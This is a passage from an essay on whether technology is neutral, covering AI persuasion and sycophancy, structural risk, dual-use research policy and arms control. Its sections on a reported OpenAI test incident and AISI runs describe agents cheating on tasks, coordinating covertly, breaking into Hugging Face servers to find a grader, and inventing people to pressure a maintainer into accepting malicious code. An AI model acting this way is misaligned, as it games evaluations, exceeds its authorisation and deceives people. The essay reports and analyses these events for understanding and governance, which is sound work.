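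Even nerve agents have a good use, since laboratories need small amounts to test antidotes and protective clothing. A defender of neutrality could therefore say that nerve agents, like knives, are only as bad as the people who use them. Morrow points out that even the Nazi gas chambers would be neutral under his strict version of the thesis, because nobody would have built them without vicious preferences. If so, the thesis cannot help anyone decide what people should be free to make or sell.

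The knife and the nerve agent differ in how people would realistically use them. Almost anything can be put to some good use and almost anything can hurt someone, so a single example of either proves nothing. Nearly everyone who buys a kitchen knife will cook with it, while very few private individuals seeking a litre of nerve agent will want it for research on antidotes. The size of the harm also matters, as does whether people could do the same thing without the product. A would-be killer who cannot buy a knife can use a screwdriver, but there is no household substitute for a nerve agent.

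Most people who use a general-purpose language model want help with something like a letter or some code, and in these uses the model is like the knife. A few may want help with a weapon, and there it may be closer to the nerve agent. A single verdict on the model is therefore rather uninformative. Developers can treat different uses differently, which knife-makers mostly cannot. They train their models to refuse some requests, and to give some kinds of answer rather than others, often by having people rate sample replies. In Morrow's terms, a refusal puts the cost of one activity back up, while the model lowers the cost of thousands of others.

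These choices become part of what users get. For example, the developers of the customer-support assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied gave extra weight to top agents' chats, and so built their own view of a good reply into its suggestions. Kroes and van de Poel's distinctions also apply to a model that a company intends to be safe. If users can get round its refusals with a little rewording, the model resembles the badly made pacemaker, and its safety is only intended. If the refusals hold, the model embodies a concern for safety, but it may still do harm in use, for example by refusing to help a software maintainer confirm that a reported flaw is real.

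Some of a model's leanings are unintended. A model can pick up a preference for certain opinions or writing styles from its training text or from the tastes of the people who rated its replies. Klenk's account applies more easily to these leanings because it depends only on what the model makes users more likely to do.

Models also differ from bridges in how long their makers' choices last. Miller thinks values in objects matter because objects outlive the people who built them. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change the model's behaviour for every user in a day. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, and anyone with the skill can retrain a copy to remove its refusals.

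### What remains of neutrality, and who is responsible

Only the moral reading of neutrality is entirely true. Objects, including the AI systems discussed so far, are not morally responsible for anything, although agents that act outside their instructions make the question harder. The causal reading is false, and the evaluative reading is true only in the narrow sense that objects do not hold values as people do.

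The moral reading does not imply that the user alone is responsible, though some people read it that way. If a gun cannot be responsible for a death, people must be, but they may include whoever designed the gun, sold it or left it in an unlocked drawer. Blaming one of them need not reduce the blame on another, just as a burglar is no less guilty because the locksmith was careless.

Kroes and van de Poel think designers have a duty to anticipate how people will really use their products, check afterwards whether they were right, and change the design if they were not. They accept that designers cannot predict everything. Morrow is more cautious about making this duty law. Predicting an invention's long-run effects is extremely hard, and engineers might stop inventing if they feared punishment for misuse they could not have foreseen. For these reasons, he thinks most research should perhaps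 remain free, even though the neutrality thesis is false.

But it is often much easier to predict which of two designs will do better than to predict a technology's whole future. Morrow's example is a website about political candidates. If the site is hard to use, lobbyists will still make the effort and ordinary voters will not, so a small layout decision affects who gains influence. It is reasonable to ask a developer who chooses between such versions to explain the choice. The same is true of an AI company that has seen its own model write working exploits. The company may have good reasons to release the model, but it can no longer say it could not have known what some users would do with it.

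## When an AI system changes its user's aims or departs from them

A tool can amplify its user's aims only if the user already has them and the tool keeps to them. A kitchen knife meets both conditions because it doesn't change what its owner wants and does nothing until someone uses it. Some AI systems change what people want or believe, and others work alone for days and choose methods that nobody approved. Even when a system does neither, many people using it separately can produce a result that none of them wanted.

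### Tools that change what people want

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek attributes a shooting to the person and the gun together. His broader theory of technological mediation holds that technologies shape how people perceive the world and which choices they see, so some of people's aims come from using the technology. One of his main examples is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. A scan shows the fetus as something separate from the mother that doctors can measure and compare with a norm, so parents may begin to think of it as a patient. If the scan suggests a serious condition, they have to decide whether to test further and perhaps whether to end the pregnancy. Many parents had no intention about this before the scan, so it had none to amplify.

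A chatbot can go further than a scanner because it can argue. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a June preprint that has since been revised, reports four experiments comparing AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations in total. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated the statement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

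The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points compared with the control group. Ordinary online workers moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, reached 8.3, although they had chosen the topics and the researchers had paid them to prepare. Many of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After this coaching, they still moved opinions by 4.1 points less than the AI did.

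The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims also changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate, and people mostly could not tell when claims were inaccurate.

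In the fourth experiment, which used real money, either human canvassers or an AI tried to persuade people to give Save the Children some of a £1 bonus. The canvassers, whose firm had raised funds for the charity for seven years, increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group. The AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and few people outside a study would spend 14 minutes reading a campaign's messages.

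Whether this counts as amplification depends on who the user is. A charity that sets up such a chatbot wants donations and gets more of them, which fits the thesis very well. But the person who chats with it wants to give because of the conversation, so the chatbot cannot have been amplifying that wish.

In these experiments, the researchers told the AI to persuade people. AI systems can also influence people without being told to, by agreeing with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. The Decoder describes one case in which someone asked whether it was all right to have hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without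 bins. The most popular answer on Reddit was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o blamed the park and called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. A single exchange with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to accept responsibility for a conflict and try to repair it. They also became more convinced that they were right, as Petrova (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior*. The experiments measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they later did.

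Flattery partly fits the amplification thesis, since it strengthens an opinion the user already had. But people who ask for advice after a quarrel often also want to know whether they were in the wrong, and may want to keep the friend. A flattering answer serves their pride but works against those other aims. Users may not notice, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the flattering AI as better and more trustworthy. A company that trains its models on users' ratings could therefore make the models more sycophantic without meaning to.

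### When everyone gets what they asked for

Morrow's fishing captains each used their boats as they intended, and together they emptied the sea of fish. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that discussions of AI tend to miss harms of this kind. Analysts usually divide the dangers into misuse, where someone uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Both categories focus attention on the last person or machine in a chain of causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, so that even careful and well-meaning people have reason to take dangerous steps. Changing one person's behaviour would then hardly change the risk.

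Their historical example is the railways of 1914. According to one prominent interpretation of the First World War, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. A government that wants peace may suspect its neighbour of preparing to attack. If it waits and the suspicion is correct, the neighbour's troops may arrive before its own have left their barracks. So it has a reason to mobilise first, and the neighbour, knowing this, has a reason to mobilise even sooner. Historians still debate how much the railways contributed to the war, but this kind of escalation can happen even when both governments are acting defensively and the trains are running exactly as planned.

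AI might have a similar effect on nuclear weapons. If it helped states track each other's missiles and submarines, a country might fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to strike early in a crisis. Any resulting war might not involve AI weapons. This is hypothetical, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe say its plausibility is uncertain.

The categories can overlap. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, which would make the death an accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher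 Rohin Shah says that "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. By that standard the Uber case is only partly structural, since the engineers could have left the emergency braking on.

If a risk is structural, the amplification thesis can be true of every use of a technology and still be a poor basis for predicting the combined effect of those uses. Punishing misuse would not help much either, because the harm can occur without anyone misusing the technology.

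### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps and chooses each step itself. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software vulnerabilities, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to attack a piece of software and retrieve hidden data as proof. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions made clear that the agent should use only one specified vulnerability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

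OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran their own commands on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the attacking agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

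Nobody had asked the agents to do any of this. Many of the tasks were probably impossible, and the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. The agents had already worked out the required answers by cheating, but they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would check how they had obtained them. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about this grader. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the answers they already had would have passed.

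The agents' written reasoning is hard to reconcile with Fortune's (2026) report in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. In that reasoning, which METR and OpenAI later examined, one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and reminded itself of the goal. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Some refused to take part, but METR estimates that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined in.

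The agents had abandoned OpenAI's purpose as well as its rules. OpenAI wanted to learn how well its models could exploit software, and cheating spoils that measurement. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and instead collected passwords and access for the group. No person wanted the attack, though OpenAI is still responsible for the conditions in which it happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its agents were breaking out of their test environments.

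METR's account has gaps. It mainly covers 7 to 13 July. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents to read most of the logs, which were enormous. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR says it cannot rule out that the agents reading the logs made mistakes or misled the investigators.

### Ten runs out of 122

Later in July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents had to complete a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI gave the seven models it tested internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, to see the most the models could do.

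In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the simulation. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs. These rates are rough, because one agent's sustained effort accounted for most of the actions and later agents reused accounts it had left behind.

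In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

AISI doesn't know whether, or when, the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem impossible within the rules. But that mistake can't fully explain the agents' behaviour, since they also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

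### Whether these are only early defects

On one view, these incidents show that AI agents are immature tools and that their makers were careless. New technologies often have dangerous faults that engineers later remove, and the incidents had ordinary causes. Both organisations had turned off protections that customers' systems normally have, and both had set some tasks that were impossible or seemed so. OpenAI says its usual monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In later tests on the same kind of task, agents were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's public product.

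This explains much of what happened in July, but a fault usually makes a tool do its job badly, whereas the agents overstepped skilfully. Bad brakes don't enable a car to find another route to its destination. OpenAI also reports that its models have cheated in more complex ways as they have become more capable.

As agents become more capable, users also leave more of the choice of means to them. A carpenter decides where each nail goes, but someone who asks an agent to repair a company's payment system by Monday leaves it hundreds of decisions. The longer the task, the harder it is to list in advance everything the agent must not do. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because with earlier models it had not been clear that this instruction was needed.

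Better safeguards can lower the failure rate without preventing the number of failures from growing as agents are used more. If, to take invented numbers, safeguards cut the rate from one run in 100 to one in 10,000, a company that runs a million tasks a day would still have 100 failures a day. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. These show that the July incident was not a one-off, but calculating a failure rate would require the total number of tasks.

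More capable models do not necessarily overstep more. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differed in AISI's runs, and some agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. This suggests that models of broadly similar ability can behave quite differently. Developers may learn to train for the better behaviour, but until they can do so reliably, an operator's good intentions are weak evidence of what a capable agent will do.

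### Where the thesis is a fair approximation

The amplification thesis works best for a system that does a short, well-defined job and returns a result its user can check. Lee's Linux scan and a request for a few lines of code are good examples. The thesis also fits a criminal who directs an agent at a chosen victim, provided the agent follows the plan. Even for these systems, it describes single uses better than the combined effect of millions.

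The idea that a technology amplifies its user's intentions is less accurate for a chatbot that people consult about what to believe or how to treat others, because its answers help form the aims it is supposed to serve. The idea is least reliable for an agent with a difficult goal, several days to work and a way to access other people's computers.

The same model can belong in any of these groups, depending on how people use it. GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a few weeks later METR's investigators used the same model, with some misgivings, to find out what had happened.

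## Why the same knowledge serves help and harm

Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol could join an attack and later help investigators reconstruct it because both tasks require much the same knowledge of how computers fail. This is an example of dual use, a term with two meanings. In arms control and export law, it generally means that something has both civilian and military uses, as a rocket can carry a weather satellite or a warhead. Biologists and AI researchers more often use it to mean that the same thing can help or harm people.

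Military uses of a technology can do good, as when an army vaccinates its soldiers, and civilian uses can do harm, as when a criminal clones a voice to steal money. A government worried about military uses mostly watches other states, but if it is worried about harm, it also has to think about gangs, lone attackers and careless laboratories.

### What inspectors can count

A state that wants a nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. The plants that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so a civilian programme can hide a military one. But inspectors can weigh the uranium at a plant and check the weight against the plant's records to see if any is missing. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) quote British experts who reached this conclusion in 1955. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons relies on such inspections.

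Objects such as missiles are also fairly easy to control, since each is in one place at a time and the police or an army can seize it. A published method is harder to control because it can be copied widely, its author cannot recall it, and nobody can count the people who have read it. Even if the author had not published it, someone else might have found it.

However, infecting or poisoning someone takes skill, equipment and materials as well as a method, so governments often try to control the step where someone turns that knowledge into a physical product. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, receive a genetic sequence as a text file and send back the DNA in a vial. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, calls them "the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists".

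Pathogens are harder to control than uranium because they are partly material and partly knowledge. A virus multiplies, so weighing a laboratory's stock reveals little, and scientists have rebuilt the extinct 1918 influenza virus. A trained AI model is even closer to pure knowledge, because it is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

### Three disputes over dangerous research

After someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the US National Academies asked a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink how to stop terrorists from exploiting biology. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before anyone carried them out, such as attempts to make a vaccine ineffective or a disease more contagious. The committee left most decisions to scientists, with universities reviewing experiments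 and journals reviewing papers, because it did not want the government to censor biology. Much of the knowledge was already public, researchers all over the world were adding to it, and medicine depended on it. The committee also proposed a national advisory board, which the government set up.

That board faced its hardest case in 2011. Teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The teams wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily and what warning signs to look for.

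In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions without the methods. In March 2012, after reviewing revised papers, it supported publishing the methods too, unanimously for the Wisconsin paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the Dutch one. Both appeared in full that year. The board had become more convinced that the results would help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and the revised papers explained the risks more clearly. The government had also failed to find a practical and legal way to give the details only to those who needed them, so the choice was between publishing them and withholding them from almost everyone.

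By then the experiments were over and reviewers had read the manuscripts, so the board was deciding very late. That month, the government issued a policy that required its funding agencies to look for such research earlier.

The third dispute began when Fabio Urbina and his colleagues at a small American company were invited to a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats. They used an AI model to design possible medicines, and normally set it to avoid toxic compounds. For the conference, they set it to favour toxic compounds instead. In under six hours, it generated about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), they admitted that they had never thought about this kind of misuse before. They published the paper as a warning but kept the list of molecules to themselves.

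The company made none of the molecules, and its computer's predictions of toxicity may be wrong. Anyone who wanted to use one of the molecules would still have to produce it, and many ingredients for known chemical weapons are under international control. But keeping the list secret achieves less than withholding a paper on H5N1 would have. Anyone with a similar model and suitable data could produce another list in an evening, whereas the flu papers contained the results of difficult laboratory work.

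### From review to prohibition

The United States previously reviewed dangerous biological research, but in May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute that followed, the government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis.

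A permanent policy followed on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ends federal funding for research that is likely to have any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more contagious or resistant to treatment, if it could also do serious damage to society. The outcomes closely follow a list in the government's 2012 policy, where they led to extra review instead of a funding ban. If such an outcome is only possible, an independent body must examine the project first. Researchers or universities that break the rules can lose up to five years of federal life sciences funding. Stopping privately funded work would require a new law.

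Scientists lose funding under the policy if they plan to make a dangerous agent, but the policy is much more lenient about knowledge. It asks scientists to consider whether the information in their findings could be dangerous, but it only suggests that journals review such papers more strictly. It also permits purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless a country or institution on a US list of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will set up a group to monitor AI in biology.

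Some scientists who want stricter controls dislike the new policy. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long called for them, told reporters that it could turn out too strict or too loose, depending on how officials interpret it. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thinks it is meant to frighten people away from infectious disease research in general. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that it will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. These critics have a fair point, because tuberculosis projects were suspended even though the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

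Funding agencies had until mid-November 2026 to tell universities how to comply, and universities have until January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspensions last until the guidance and the committees are in place.

On 5 November 2026 the government also tightened the checkpoint that Ram describes. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, federally funded scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it from approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and check orders for dangerous sequences, which they previously did voluntarily. The rules take effect over 340 days. Gronvall notes that they do not cover machines already in laboratories.

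They also don't cover buyers without federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should close this gap and that a suitable text already exists. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to have some effect abroad even without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

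### When publication helps the defender

The H5N1 board had no agreed method for deciding whether a paper would be more useful to attackers or to the people trying to stop them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer one in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They leave aside the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, and ask only how publication affects misuse.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing a discovery does little to help a hostile state that could make the discovery itself. It also does little to help people who cannot understand the research or lack the equipment to apply it. Publication therefore gives the most help to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it.

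Suppose that 1,000 groups would like to misuse a discovery (the numbers here are invented). If 100 could make it without the paper and 600 could not apply it even with the paper, publication helps the other 300. If the researchers also release a simple tool that all but 200 groups could use, the paper and tool together help 700. What researchers release can therefore matter as much as whether they publish.

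Defenders, too, may already know what they read or be unable to use it. But they also need a fix, which someone must be able to invent and which must then reach everyone at risk at a bearable cost.

The Linux flaw Copy Fail shows why software researchers usually favour disclosure. Keeping the flaw secret would have offered limited protection, because other people with similar tools might well have found it. Lee's report soon led to a complete repair that administrators could install over the internet. The later public announcement gave them a reason to hurry, though distributing the fix was still the weak point.

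With a new pathogen, most of these conditions are worse for defenders. Few attackers could make the discovery themselves, so a paper may give them something they would never have had. A vaccine can take years to develop, and there is still none for HIV. Even if one exists, health workers have to give it to people one at a time, and some people will refuse it. The main argument for publication is that few attackers have the skill to use such a paper, but an AI model that could guide them through the work would weaken that argument.

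Shevlane and Dafoe describe a computer security researcher who applied the habits of software to physical locks. In 2003 he published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Uranium enrichment is a more extreme case, because plans for a centrifuge help a country to build a bomb but do not help its neighbour to build a better shelter.

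AI researchers also borrowed the idea of "responsible disclosure" from software security. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of its full GPT-2 language model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews, and called the delay an experiment in responsible disclosure. A critic who had built a copy of GPT-2 objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe think both sides relied too much on the comparison with software. When criminals faked a chief executive's voice by phone, they exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which a software patch can't fix.

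"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosing software vulnerabilities does. This is plausible for tools that deceive people, but less obvious for models that find flaws in code, because defenders can patch those flaws.

Researchers often say that holding back a paper is pointless because a rival will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This advice is sensible if the field can agree on a rule, but difficult to follow otherwise, because a laboratory that holds back would, like Morrow's fishing captains, give something up without preventing the harm.

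### Why treaties control some technologies and not others

States have agreed to limit missiles, warships and nuclear material, all of which have civilian counterparts, but they have no treaty limiting cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe attribute such differences to two properties of a technology. The first is distinguishability, or how easily states can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. The political scientist Robert Jervis had earlier applied the same idea to offensive and defensive weapons. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

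If outsiders cannot tell a technology's military and civilian uses apart, they need close inspections to catch cheating, but if the technology is also widespread, those inspections reveal too much. An inspector who visits drone factories to look for armed drones will also learn about the country's other drones and its commercial secrets. States can usually cope with one of these problems. Warships were widespread but easy to recognise, so the naval powers of the 1920s could rely on their own intelligence services. The purpose of a nuclear plant is hard to identify, but such plants are few and isolated, so states could let inspectors in. Vaynman and Volpe say that a technology with both problems is in the "dead zone".

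Their best evidence comes from technologies that changed. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. Both countries launched satellites and warheads on similar rockets from similar pads, so the Americans demanded inspections, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in underground silos, which distinguished them from space rockets, so the Americans dropped their demand and the two sides agreed on limits.

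Peaceful and military uses of space technology became harder to tell apart during the 1960s and 1970s. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could recognise each other's military satellites, and a 1967 treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit. By the late 1970s, both armies and businesses relied on satellites, and a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

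Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies and found five that had been in the dead zone. Only biotechnology produced an arms control agreement while there, and that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no effective means of verification. Five cases are not many, and Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies themselves. States may also have refused some agreements simply because they wanted the weapons. But the two superpowers signed a missile treaty in 1979 while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were failing, so hostility alone cannot explain the different outcomes.

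The same AI model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, and an inspector might have to study its inner workings to learn which. Armies and businesses are also building AI into almost everything, so a close inspection could expose a lot of other information. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect attempts to limit military AI to fail. They suggest that states instead agree on rules of behaviour, such as what they will not do with AI, although violations would then be discovered only after the damage was done.

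Others reply that AI depends on computer chips, which inspectors can count. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues point out that training the most advanced models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. The data centres that house these chips are hard to hide because of the electricity they use. Like uranium, the chips are therefore easier to track than a published method.

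Vaynman and Volpe's evidence does not settle this, because their study left out components such as microprocessors. They excluded components partly because states have had little to gain from limiting them, and they expected most of the excluded technologies to be widespread and hard to tell apart by purpose. This is true of ordinary microprocessors, but the chips used to train the largest models are far less common.

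Even so, inspectors who count chips can learn how much computing a country can do, but not what the computing is for. They could perhaps verify a limit on the size of training runs, but to verify a ban on military models they would have to examine the models themselves. They would also have few chips to count after training, since a finished model can be copied and needs far fewer chips to run. Hardware monitoring looks promising for an agreement to slow or cap the largest models, but much less so for one that separates good uses from bad.

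### Dual-use AI in law

Lawmakers have similarly used computing power as a measurable sign of a danger that is hard to define. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created the category of "dual-use foundation model" for large, general-purpose models that performed very well, or could easily be altered to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

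Since nobody can be sure what a model will do before it is trained, the order also set a provisional threshold. Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and share the results of their safety tests. Such a threshold is easy to check, but it can exclude a small model with a dangerous speciality and include a large, harmless one.

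President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the category lost its legal force before the government had done much with it. The European Union's AI Act has a comparable rule but uses the term "systemic risk" instead of dual use. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to assess and reduce serious dangers.

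The COINS Act, which Trump signed in December 2025, lets the Treasury restrict American investment in sensitive technologies in rival countries. According to the National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* (2026), the Treasury may set technical parameters for the AI systems that the law covers. These parameters determine which foreign projects Americans may finance, but they do not limit which models American companies may build or release.

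The Treasury proposed detailed rules in October 2026 and added biotechnology to the list. The draft's "prohibited" technologies include vaccines, antibodies and some software for biological research, all of which doctors and scientists use to protect people. BioSpace's *US explores China biotech restrictions, exempts licensing deals* reports that the Treasury acknowledged that restrictions might themselves damage national security if they led to serious risks to public health, and asked for comments on how likely that was.

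## How the offence-defence balance is defined and measured

Restricting a dual-use technology improves security only if attackers lose more from the restriction than defenders do. Judging this requires a way to compare attack with defence. Political scientists worked out the main ideas while studying wars between states, and other researchers later extended them to software and biology, where they apply less well.

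### The security dilemma

Many of the steps that a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, a problem that Jervis (1978) describes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. A householder can bar the windows against burglars without alarming the neighbours, but states often have no such option. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and the same ships could raid other countries' coasts and cut off Germany's trade and colonies. No world government can protect the threatened states, so they arm in reply, and everyone may end up worse off even if no state wanted to conquer another.

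According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. The second is distinguishability, or whether other states can tell if a state's posture (the weapons it buys and its plans for using them) is defensive or offensive.

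Jervis divides offence-defence advantage into two questions, one about money and one about timing. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar that its rival spends on forces for attack. This mainly affects arms races. In an invented example, one state adds $100 million of forces and its neighbour can restore its own safety for $50 million. The first state replies with $25 million, and so on. The increases shrink, and the race ends after the two have spent about $200 million between them. If each reply instead had to be 50% larger than the last increase, the increases would go from $100 million to $150 million to $225 million and keep growing.

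The part about timing concerns whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait. This matters most in a crisis, when a large first-mover advantage puts governments under pressure to act first, as railway timetables may have done in 1914. Jervis compares their position with that of a police officer in a dark alley facing someone who seems to be holding a weapon.

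Like technology, geography affects the balance. Oceans and mountains slow invaders, and states have tried to create similar obstacles. Russia built its railways with a wider gauge than its neighbours', which complicated supply for any army crossing the border, including Russia's. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths as large as America's, and the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan could still have taken the Philippines, but neither navy could easily have fought its way across the ocean to attack the other's home waters.

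Telling defensive weapons from offensive ones is often hard. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga, who took part in the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought that a weapon's character depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis accepts that no simple definition works, but he thinks some cases are fairly clear. Land-based nuclear missiles can destroy the other side's missiles in a surprise attack, so each new one threatens the rival. The submarine-launched missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to hit most military targets and were not the main weapon against other submarines. A country could therefore build more of them to secure its own ability to retaliate without weakening its rival's.

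The two variables combine into four "worlds":

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive postures look alike | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. | The dilemma exists but is milder. States can be fairly safe without frightening each other much. |
| Offensive and defensive postures look different | There is no dilemma, but aggression can succeed. An aggressor's purchases give some warning. | Doubly stable. States can protect themselves without threatening anyone. |

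Jervis thinks that most of history has come closest to the top right-hand corner. Fortifications usually made defence easier, but the armies that supported them could also attack. In the bottom left-hand corner, being able to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones helps less than it might seem to. If defence is expensive enough, even a peaceful state may buy offensive weapons, and its neighbours will then have trouble knowing that it is peaceful.

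### Ratios and probabilities

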